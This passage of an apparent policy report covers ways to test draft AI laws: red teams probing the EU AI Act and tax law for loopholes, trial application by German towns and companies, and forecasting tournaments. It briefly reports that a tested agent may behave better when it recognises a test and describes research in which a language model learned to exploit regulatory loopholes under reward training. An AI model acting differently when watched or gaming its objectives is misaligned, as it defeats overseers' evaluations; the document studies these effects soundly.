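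Using the real agent removes the problem of imitation but leaves others. The agent may behave better if it recognises a test, and the developer may replace it a month later. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 3,000 incidents.

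## Can a draft rule be attacked or tried out before it becomes law?

Drafters can start looking for flaws in a law without a simulation, by testing its text while they can still change it. A red team can attack the wording, or the officials and companies the law would bind can try it out.

### Thinking like a company that wants to avoid the rule

A red team has to agree on what its imaginary opponent is willing to do. Almost any rule fails against a company that lies, so discovering this wouldn't help the drafters much. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a study of the EU AI Act, includes only tactics in which a company obeys the letter of the law, undermines its purpose, and gains something, such as lower compliance costs. Legal scholars call this "avoision" because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

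The Act gives companies a reason to escape its duties without breaking the law. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some AI systems into compliance can cost as much as €400,000. The highest fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues sort the ways of escaping these duties by how much of the Act the company avoids.

A company avoids all of the Act's requirements if the Act doesn't cover its system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company could have an employee approve each of the system's recommendations and argue that a human makes the decisions. People tend to rely too much on such recommendations, so the danger to the public might be just as great. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers similarly used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't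 cover. The suggested fix is to state in the Act or its technical standards that a system stays in scope even if a human reviewer is added.

If the Act does cover the system, the company can look for an exemption. Many systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt, but the Act doesn't define these licences. A company could publish a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, or leave out the documentation, and claim the exemption while sharing little of value. Japan used a research exemption in international whaling rules in a similar way, killing about 330 whales a year. Technical standards could close the open-source gap by specifying what a company has to publish.

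A company that can't get an exemption can still try to qualify for a category with fewer duties. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose "systemic risk", and it gives their developers extra duties. A developer could train a model above this threshold and use it to teach a smaller one below it, a technique called distillation. It could also spread the training over so many devices that nobody can measure the total. Yew and colleagues recommend standards for counting computing power in such cases, and suggest that independent assessors judge the risks instead of the companies.

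Carmakers have exploited categories in the same way. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck because light trucks faced looser environmental rules than passenger cars. But imported light trucks were taxed, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats.

These precedents show that companies use such tactics, but not that they will use them under the AI Act. When the paper came out, courts had not yet interpreted the Act and little avoidance had been documented. Some of the tactics may fail. For example, a company might run its AI abroad and send only the results to the EU, but the Act's drafters foresaw this and covered foreign systems whose output is meant for use there. A red team's finding is therefore only a possible loophole until a lawyer has checked it against the whole Act.

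### Attacking the inspectorate's computing threshold

Suppose the invented inspectorate requires a licence to train any model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as New York's. The table applies the three groups of tactics to this rule and shows how each repair creates a new problem.

| Aim | Tactic | Repair | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of scope | A foreign subsidiary trains the model and the developer imports it | Also require a licence to sell or run the model | Sellers may not know how a foreign supplier trained it |
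| Claim an exemption | If parliament exempts research, the developer calls every training run research | End the exemption once customers use the model | Inspectors hear of the model only after training |
| Land in a lighter category | A model trained abroad with 3 × 10^26 operations teaches one that needs only 2 × 10^25 | Count the larger model's operations too | A small firm that adapts a large open model needs a licence |

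The drafters could protect the small firm by exempting anyone who adds less than 10 percent of the threshold to an existing model. But a developer could improve the same model in 20 steps, each adding 9 percent of the threshold, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26 operations. That is nearly twice the threshold, and the developer would never need a licence. To prevent this, the drafters would have to add up all of a company's additions to a model, and then decide whether two subsidiaries count as one company.

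A red-team finding is most useful to drafters if it identifies the exploited clause, lists the company's steps in order and estimates what the company gains. The drafters can then change the clause, give the inspectorate the power to change it later, or leave the gap open and say why. If they change it, the red team should attack the new version too, and someone should check whether it applies to firms that nobody meant to regulate.

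### Thirteen experts and a tax bill

The US tax law of 2017 is a useful case because few red teams have published their findings before a law passed. On 7 December 2017, while Congress was still working on the law, 13 tax experts published a list of weaknesses in the House and Senate bills, *The Games They Will Play* (Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues, 2017). Congressional negotiators released the combined bill on the evening of Friday 15 December. By Monday, with votes due that week, the experts had produced an update on which weaknesses remained.

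Avi-Yonah and colleagues had described four ways for states to help residents get around a new $10,000 limit on deducting state and local taxes from federal taxable income, and the update shows that the combined bill blocked only one. Under the earlier bills, people could deduct property taxes but not state income taxes, so a state could have raised its property taxes and cut its income tax. The combined bill allowed both deductions under the same limit, which made the swap pointless. States could still replace income taxes with taxes on employers' payrolls, taxes on businesses, or "donations" to the state that earned the donor a tax credit.

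Another weakness was that people could use companies as tax shelters. The bill taxed corporate profits at 21 percent, while the top rate on an individual's interest income was 40.8 percent. At that rate, someone who earned $100 in interest would keep $59.20. If a company they owned earned the $100 and paid it out at once, they would keep $60.20 after both taxes, only $1 more. But if they left the money in the company, $79 would stay invested, and they could often postpone the second tax for decades or avoid it entirely. The negotiators added no safeguards against this.

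The negotiators both tightened and loosened a new 20 percent deduction for owners of certain businesses. They lowered the income limit for lawyers, doctors and some other professionals, so fewer highly paid lawyers could qualify just by becoming partners or contractors. But they also let owners claim the deduction for businesses that paid no wages, as long as the businesses owned enough property. Avi-Yonah and colleagues pointed out that this could reward a firm for replacing workers with machines.

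The experts returned to the law in a journal article, *The Games They Will Play* (Kamin, Gamage and colleagues, 2019). By then, some states were changing how they raised revenue in order to get around the limit. In August 2018 the Treasury had proposed regulations against the donation scheme and some abuses of the business deduction. Kamin and colleagues thought the proposed rules on the business deduction would still leave room for abuse.

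This is good evidence that experts can find real weaknesses in a complicated bill within days, but weaker evidence that they can predict which ones people will exploit. They gave no probabilities, and nobody has counted how many of the schemes they described were never used. The states' response was also among the easiest to foresee, because many states already gave tax credits for donations. All 13 experts had signed a text that called the rush to a vote irresponsible, so they weren't neutral judges of the bill.

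It is also unclear whether Congress changed anything because of the list. It left most of the problems in place, much as British ministers did with those found in Exercise Cygnus. The experts thought some of the problems had no technical fix. The bill favoured contractors over employees and architects over lawyers without any clear reason, so tax inspectors had no principle for deciding where to draw the line. The inspectorate's threshold could develop the same weakness. It makes sense while computing power is a fair guide to danger, but if small models become as dangerous as large ones, inspectors will be defending a threshold that is no longer a good measure of danger.

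### When the enforcer is the opponent

Chilson (2024), in *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, argues that red teams should also consider how officials might abuse a law. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Chilson, a lawyer who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission, assumes that a prosecutor wants publicity and big wins, whereas he says the bill's supporters assumed its enforcers would be cautious and fair. A settlement counts as a win even though no court has judged the case, and companies often settle because fighting is expensive.

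In one of his scenarios, set in 2030, a security company's faulty update stops millions of computers in California from starting, causing $400 million in damage and one serious injury. A small subcontractor had used a large AI model to check the code. A prosecutor pursues the model's developer because it is famous and has the most money. The damage is below the bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill also covers other grave harms of "comparable severity". The prosecutor presents the accident as evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care.

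In another scenario, a senior official wants to stop AI development altogether. Whenever a developer submits its safety plan, the official opens an investigation into whether the plan is adequate, demands more information and perhaps asks a court to halt the work in the meantime.

Chilson openly opposes the bill, and he assumed the worst officials he could imagine. Still, anyone can check that the phrase "comparable severity" weakens the $500 million threshold, and a drafter could define or delete it. We can only speculate about how often prosecutors would stretch the phrase and whether judges would let them. No case will settle those questions, since the governor vetoed the bill.

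There is some evidence that this kind of criticism improves drafts. California's legislators amended a bill to remove criminal penalties, fees on developers and a new agency's power to invent requirements before a model's release. According to Chilson, many of the changes addressed concerns that the bill's supporters had dismissed as fanciful.

A chief inspector might treat every 72-hour report as an admission of wrongdoing and demand the full $500 million. Developers would soon report as little as possible. The drafters could forbid fines based only on a prompt report, but then a developer might report every trivial fault to protect itself, and the inspectorate's 40 staff would have to read all the reports. One group of red-teamers should therefore play the developers and another the inspectors, since fixing a problem that one group finds may give the other a new way to exploit the rule.

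Testing a draft rule can be as simple as an interview. In Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast host questioned Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's frontier AI law, about the bill's definitions and requirements. The host called himself "a sort of red teamer".

### Searching for loopholes by machine

American tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, and a loophole may depend on how a new clause interacts with an old one. No expert can check every combination, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that found a loophole in a test case by simulating tax planning. The prototype needs the law written as formal rules that a computer can follow, and the language models of the time weren't good enough at translating legal text into them.

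Another approach is to give the legal text directly to a language model. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax schemes, two of them based on flaws in the 2017 law. Each took an expert at least nine hours to prepare. The researchers then changed one step in every scheme so that it clearly failed. Three leading models still classified between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered schemes as potentially viable, while an expert would have rejected them all.

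A drafter using those models would have wasted a lot of time on loopholes that don't exist. But an even older model, OpenAI's o1-preview, invented a scheme that appears both workable and new. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, so the error rates are out of date, but drafters should still run the same check on whatever model they use.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a backtest on 32 real sets of rules, covering subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, whose loopholes the authorities had later closed or restricted. They removed these corrections and had a language model write plans for scoring well under the old rules. A second model scored the plans, and the researchers trained the first to get higher scores without ever telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found a loophole, they added a rule against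 it and continued.

On average, the plans exploited about 61 percent of the weaknesses that the real corrections had addressed. The same number of plans from the untrained model exploited about 54 percent, so most of the success didn't depend on the training.

Memory could also explain some of this result, because these loopholes are public knowledge. But it can't explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues also tested the trained model on 40 invented sets of rules, half of them set in fictional worlds, and it found about 52 percent of the planted loopholes. The invented rules may have been easier than a real bill, since a language model wrote the first drafts and built them around well-known types of flaw.

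The system's corrections were less impressive. Many banned the visible form of a trick but left the underlying mechanism intact, as the 10 percent rule in the inspectorate's licensing threshold did. In five cases that ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Liu and colleagues describe such output as hypotheses for experts to check. The institutions in their tests were all simulated.

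Drafters can roughly estimate how many loopholes remain in a new rule by running two separate searches. They can't get this number from a success rate on old rules, even a good one. Suppose lawyers find 12 loopholes in the inspectorate's law, a machine finds 10, and six are on both lists. The lawyers found six of the machine's 10, or 60 percent. If they also found 60 percent of all the loopholes, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different loopholes, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the obvious loopholes, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

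### German towns try out the building code

Trial application tests whether people who intend to obey a rule can do so. Germany has a well-established version for building law, called a *Planspiel* ("planning game"), in which local authorities apply a draft law to cases from their own files and report what happens. Despite the name, it has no opposing sides. *Planspiel zur Novellierung des Bauplanungsrechts* (2012), from the German Institute of Urban Affairs (Difu), documents one such exercise.

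Bunzel, Coulmas and colleagues (2024), in *Planspiel zur BauGB-Novelle 2023/2024*, report on a trial of a large reform of Germany's federal building code. The housing association vhw and Difu ran the trial, which began in October 2023 (vhw, 2024). Six municipalities of very different sizes took part, including Leipzig, Hanover and the small town of Hemsbach. Their officials received a list of questions about the draft, picked planning procedures they had already handled, and worked out how each would have gone under the new rules. They compared results at three workshops in Berlin, and the organisers visited each municipality once.

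The officials then judged each clause. Under one clause, a municipality should normally adopt a development plan within a year of publishing it for comment. Five of the six wanted to drop it. They usually met this deadline already, and when they missed it, the cause was often outside their control. Only Hemsbach thought the clause made sense.

Another clause limited the environmental report to a third of the plan's written justification. Most of the municipalities expected little change in practice, and four would have preferred a clearer description of what the report must contain. Under the draft clause, officials would know they had to shorten the report but not what they could leave out.

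A third clause would have involved the public in developing a plan's aims, not just in discussing them. All six municipalities expected this to cause extra work and delays. Leipzig also noticed that, until the aims were settled, a city could not use its legal powers to hold back building projects that might conflict with the future plan.

The municipalities generally found all three clauses easy to understand. A survey of the text's clarity alone would have missed these problems, which appeared when officials worked through a real procedure.

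The verdicts aren't neutral, though, because officials have a reason to dislike any duty that gives them more work, even if residents would benefit from it. Bunzel and colleagues also say the exercise aimed for authenticity rather than representativeness and covered administration but not politics. A town council might welcome public involvement that its planning department finds inconvenient.

By October 2024, the bill included some of the municipalities' suggestions and a parliamentary committee was discussing others, according to bdla's *BauGB amendment in parliament, simulation game published* (2024). Magnus Krusenotto, the project's leader, also said in a statement published by vhw that the bill included some of the suggestions. Neither account identifies the clauses, so it is hard to judge how much the trial improved the law.

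No one can compare the officials' expectations with what happened in practice either, because the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 and parliament never passed the bill. By April 2026 experts were commenting on a new draft reform, for example in the *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Städtebau- und Raumordnungsrechts* (2026) by the Deutscher Verband für Wohnungswesen, Städtebau und Raumordnung.

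### Fifty-three companies try out the AI Act

The best-known trial of an AI law took place in June and July 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Open Loop, a programme supported by Meta, partnered with authorities from Estonia and Malta, recruited 53 companies and gave them three weeks of tasks on an online forum. The tasks covered the roles of different companies, risk management, data quality, technical documentation, and transparency and human oversight (Andrade and Zarra, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

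For each subject, the participants read extracts from the draft and answered multiple-choice and open questions. Some questions were about their own products and others about invented cases, such as a hospital that uses a company's machine learning model. This test was less demanding than the German one because the companies mostly judged whether they could comply and didn't have to prove it. For example, 77 percent agreed that they could describe their system's "intended purpose", as the draft defined the term.

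Most participants considered the provisions they saw clear and feasible, but they found some serious problems. They thought the draft's requirement that data be complete and free of errors was almost impossible to meet, and preferred the European Parliament's proposed wording, which asked companies to meet it as far as possible. They were also unsure how to document some characteristics of their systems, and found it hard to foresee how customers might misuse those systems.

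The draft also divides companies into "providers", who develop a system, and "users", who apply it. Participants understood the definitions, but 45 percent disagreed that the distinction is always clear in practice. Many companies are both, because they build their products from other companies' AI. In the hospital example, most participants called the hospital the user, but some added that this could change if the hospital supplied its own data or built the model into a system of its own.

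These results have several limitations. Meta, whose own AI the Act would regulate, helped design and run the programme. Most companies joined after a personal invitation. Meta offered them sessions with its AI researchers, and some of those that continued to the next phase received advertising credits. Only four of the 53 companies had more than 250 employees, and 42 had fewer than 50. About half the participants had little or no experience complying with digital regulation, so their confidence may be misplaced.

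The bias doesn't affect every finding equally. Anyone who has worked with large datasets can confirm that they contain errors, whoever paid for the study. Companies that want weaker rules would be expected to call the draft unworkable, yet most of them called it clear and feasible. But several participants sold AI governance tools, and complicated rules could bring them customers. Meta largely chose the participants, so the percentages are a poor guide to what European AI companies in general thought.

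An inspectorate could reduce this bias by paying for its own trial and picking companies at random from those the law would cover. If there were only ten developers, it could include them all. It should also ask for finished work. If a company says it can describe its model's risks, the inspectorate can ask for the description and have an independent expert read it.

### What honest and hostile readers find

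The two methods sometimes reveal different problems in the same clause. Open Loop's companies found the line between provider and user unclear because their products combine several firms' work. Yew and colleagues expect companies to exploit that line, because providers have the heaviest duties. A provider could describe its system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for anything else takes over the provider's duties. The clause would be open to this abuse even if the 77 percent of companies that felt able to describe their system's purpose were all correct.

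Sometimes a trial and a red team each miss what the other finds. Leipzig's officials knew their own procedures and found a side effect that an outsider would probably have overlooked. But companies in a trial have little reason to reveal how they would get around the rule, especially if the future regulator is watching. A red team has no reason to hide such workarounds, but it has no access to company files, and it may spend its time on clever schemes and miss an ordinary duty that is impossible to carry out.

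A red team testing the 72-hour reporting rule would exploit the loophole in the word "determining". In a trial, the drafters could instead give all ten developers the same 20 real incidents, with the names removed, and ask which ones they would report and when the 72 hours would begin. If all ten agreed on only eight incidents, the definition of a serious incident would be too vague, and a dishonest developer could use that vagueness to avoid reporting. If the companies needed more than 72 hours to establish the basic facts in half the cases, the drafters could ask for a short notice within 72 hours and a full report later.

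It makes sense to run the trial before the red team's final attack, because changes that make a rule easier to follow can also make it easier to avoid. For example, if the rule allowed a short first notice, a developer could send two vague sentences on the third day and then nothing for a month. The red team would probably spot this, and the drafters could then set a deadline for the full report and list the facts the first notice must contain.

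Neither method can predict what the enforcer will do with the finished rule. Avi-Yonah and colleagues thought the American tax authority could stop some of the schemes they described despite years of budget cuts, but only with leadership from the administration. Andrade and Zarra warned that technical documentation would become a "paper tiger" unless regulators had enough qualified staff to assess it. Chilson feared the opposite, that the enforcer would be too enthusiastic. The same text could lead to any of these outcomes. Even if every developer understood the 72-hour rule and none could avoid it, the inspectorate could still leave the reports unread because the minister didn't want a quarrel with the country's largest AI company.

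## How accurate are forecasting tournaments on AI and policy?

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions that each have a closing date and a rule for settling the answer. An example is "Will the inspectorate fine a developer before 31 December 2029, according to its public register?" Forecasters can usually revise their probabilities as news arrives. After the closing date, the organisers calculate Brier scores, where lower is better. For a forecast of 70 percent, there are two possible scores:

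- If the inspectorate fines a developer, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100 percent instead worsens the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50 percent worsens it to 0.25.

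Organisers also pool the forecasts, usually by taking the average or the median. Suppose one person says 40 percent and another says 80. If the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their pooled forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.40 and the pooled forecast scores 0.36. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, but pooling can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

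### The record in geopolitics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political experts in the 1980s. He was struck that respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a large tournament on forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it.

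The project called the most accurate 2 percent of participants in a given year "superforecasters". Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, cite research showing that these people stayed accurate over several years, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky. The project also ran randomised experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals, according to *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions.

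Forecasts from larger crowds have also done fairly well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. Accuracy also requires distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a quarter of new regulators meet their targets, a forecaster who gives every regulator a 25 percent chance will match that frequency but won't show which regulators are more likely to succeed.

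### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But both groups expected too little progress on AI, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. The table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave to the actual outcomes.

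| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four outcomes, so these aren't four independent mistakes. The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The near-tie between the two groups over 38 questions is therefore a poor guide to whom the inspectorate's drafters should ask about AI.

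Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which were the subject of many of the questions. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but the evidence that it beat "no change" is weak, and it did not clearly beat the trend. Forecasts about a new regulator have the same problem. Someone who predicts every month that it will impose no fine may be right 30 times in a row and still miss the one fine that matters.

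Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions are about 2030 or 2040, so its accuracy can't be fully scored for years, but AI progress has already exceeded several forecasts.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress within weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five problems when earlier models had each solved one.

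Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the evaluator METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. By then, both experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

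The largest surprise came in mathematics. In LEAP's first waves, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous problems. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is also one of the seven. The 60 percent forecast would score a respectable 0.16, because the Brier score doesn't penalise it for an event that came 14 years before the deadline. The error is clearer in forecasts with a shorter deadline. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 percent chance of AI solving such a problem that year, which would score 0.90.

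The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecasts in a 2025 survey were about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The AI 2027 team also made its largest error on public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something close to the AI 2027 worldview, so the survey may have attracted people who already expected rapid progress.

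It is safer to plan the inspectorate for the faster forecasts as well as the median. If a quarter of experts expect AI agents to do a month's work unaided by the time the inspectorate opens, the drafters should check whether its procedures would still work in that case.

### When a vote share becomes a probability

One of LEAP's first results misled readers because of how the institute worded the question. The survey described futures with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

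Readers raised two objections. The first was that a scenario can be the closest of three and still describe what happened poorly, so the institute agreed to make clear that the question was only about the best match. The second was that the number wasn't the probability that a scenario would be the best match. One expert might answer 23 percent because they were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", which would mean that "rapid" had no chance of winning the vote. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody would.

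The Forecasting Research Institute changed the report again. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in the report is now described as expecting 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction leaves the forecasts unchanged, but readers cannot tell from them how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved at forecasting faster than many forecasters expected. ForecastBench, another project of the institute, tests them on events that haven't happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) still found superforecasters ahead. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually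 Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports on a LEAP survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences between the old and new questions, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

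Good Judgment adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It also suspects that the AIs copy market prices on questions taken from prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but others can check its claim about copying. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants and found none that clearly beat the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either.

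The forecasting platform Metaculus gives professionals and AI systems the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

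In these results, the best AI systems are roughly level with top human forecasters on ordinary questions. This matters for the inspectorate mainly because AI forecasts are faster and cheaper. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while drafters can put hundreds of questions to an AI system in a day. But AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, so adding them to a human panel may not correct the panel's most important error.

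### Forecasting what a government will do

Many more tournament questions have been about AI's abilities than about the institutions that will oversee it. One exception comes from a three-hour workshop described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy estimated how likely the government was to lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that this AI first appears in the United States by 2035.

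The organisers defined their terms with unusual care. The government counts as the project's leader only if it decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. A company's training run would not count if the president could halt it but let it finish, and the company kept the model. In principle, a randomised trial could show whether an AI is powerful enough. Judges would compare what research teams achieve in ten weeks without recent AI and in one week with the new system. If nobody runs the trial, a panel of experts decides.

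The average forecast was 34 percent. Forecasters averaged 28 percent and experts 40 percent. Participants considered a government-led group of laboratories the most likely form, at 14 percent, and gave only a 4 percent chance to nationalising a company partway through. They were very unsure. Their 90 percent intervals ran from 11 to 61 percent on average, and discussion hardly changed their estimates.

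The historical data they received could support very different answers. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects in the organisers' collection of 35 American innovations, but only 23 percent of the past AI developments. Someone has to decide which group the new AI belongs to, and that choice can affect the forecast more than anything learned in the workshop. The forecast is still open, so we can't yet use it to judge how accurate such workshops are.

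Official cost estimates for regulations are a better source of evidence, because researchers can compare them with what companies later paid. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) makes this comparison for 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules. Officials overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. Their estimates of the cost per unit, such as a tonne of pollution removed, were often about right. The totals were too high partly because the rules achieved less than officials had expected, for example because some firms didn't comply, so the benefits may have been smaller too.

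The inspectorate's budget could go wrong in the same way. Suppose officials expect developers to file 600 incident reports a year and spend $50,000 on each, for a total of $30 million. If developers file only 200, the total will be $10 million. The rule will look cheaper than expected because incidents went unreported, even though officials were right about the cost of each report. A tournament should therefore ask separately about the number of reports and the cost of each.

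### Does accuracy make forecasts useful?

In 2026, a dispute began over whether forecasting deserves its charitable funding. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that forecasting has not proven very useful and that the effective altruism movement should stop paying for it. Its author, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, mainly objects that enthusiasts ask how forecasts could improve decisions, when they should start with a problem and look for whatever solves it.

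Defenders replied that forecasting research is more like public statistics or think-tank work, whose influence is spread out and hard to measure. A commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* recalled that prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99 percent chance of winning the 2016 election, and credited prediction markets for the more sensible odds those outlets publish today. This is plausible, but the outlets may also have learned from their mistake in 2016.

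Accuracy alone doesn't establish that forecasts are useful. The Sigma war games produced a good warning about bombing North Vietnam, but the US government bombed it anyway. A fair test would give forecasts to a randomly chosen half of a ministry's policy teams and compare how often each half later had to reverse a decision. Until someone runs such a test, the case for funding forecasting tournaments rests mostly on anecdotes, as does much of the case against it.

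Another objection concerns forecasts that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. A probability could be based on similar past events or a reliable theory, but they find neither for human extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 percent.

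A forecaster can have a good track record and still greatly overestimate the chance of rare events. Suppose a forecaster is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1 percent, even when the true chance is one in a million. Each time such an event doesn't happen, the overestimate adds only about 0.0001 to their Brier score for that question. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect the flaw reliably with this score.

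The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. They treat these problems as a reason to improve the questions and explanations.

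The best reply is that officials can't avoid judging how likely something is. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* points out that researchers who write plans for a government AI project are already betting that one is plausible, and that words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. A number at least makes the disagreement visible, but it is still a guess, so the objection about legitimacy remains. A minister can reasonably use a 3 percent estimate to decide what to investigate, but would need better grounds to close a company.

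The objection is much weaker for frequent, near-term events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records are invaluable in geopolitics, and Narayanan is a co-author of the LEAP paper. Forecasting whether an agency will fill its posts within a year is more like forecasting ordinary political events than forecasting human extinction.

### Four questions about the inspectorate

A tournament couldn't score the question "Will the inspectorate work?", even though an inspectorate is a fairly ordinary institution. If it imposes no fines by 2030, supporters can say that developers obeyed the law, and critics can say that inspectors missed the violations. The organisers could let a panel of experts vote on the answer, as LEAP does, but forecasters would then be predicting the inspectorate's reputation among those experts rather than whether it worked.

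It is better to split the question up. If the inspectorate opens on 1 January 2028, a tournament could score the four questions in the table, each listed with a detail that the organisers should settle before anyone makes a forecast.

| Question | Who settles it | Detail to settle first |
|---|---|---|
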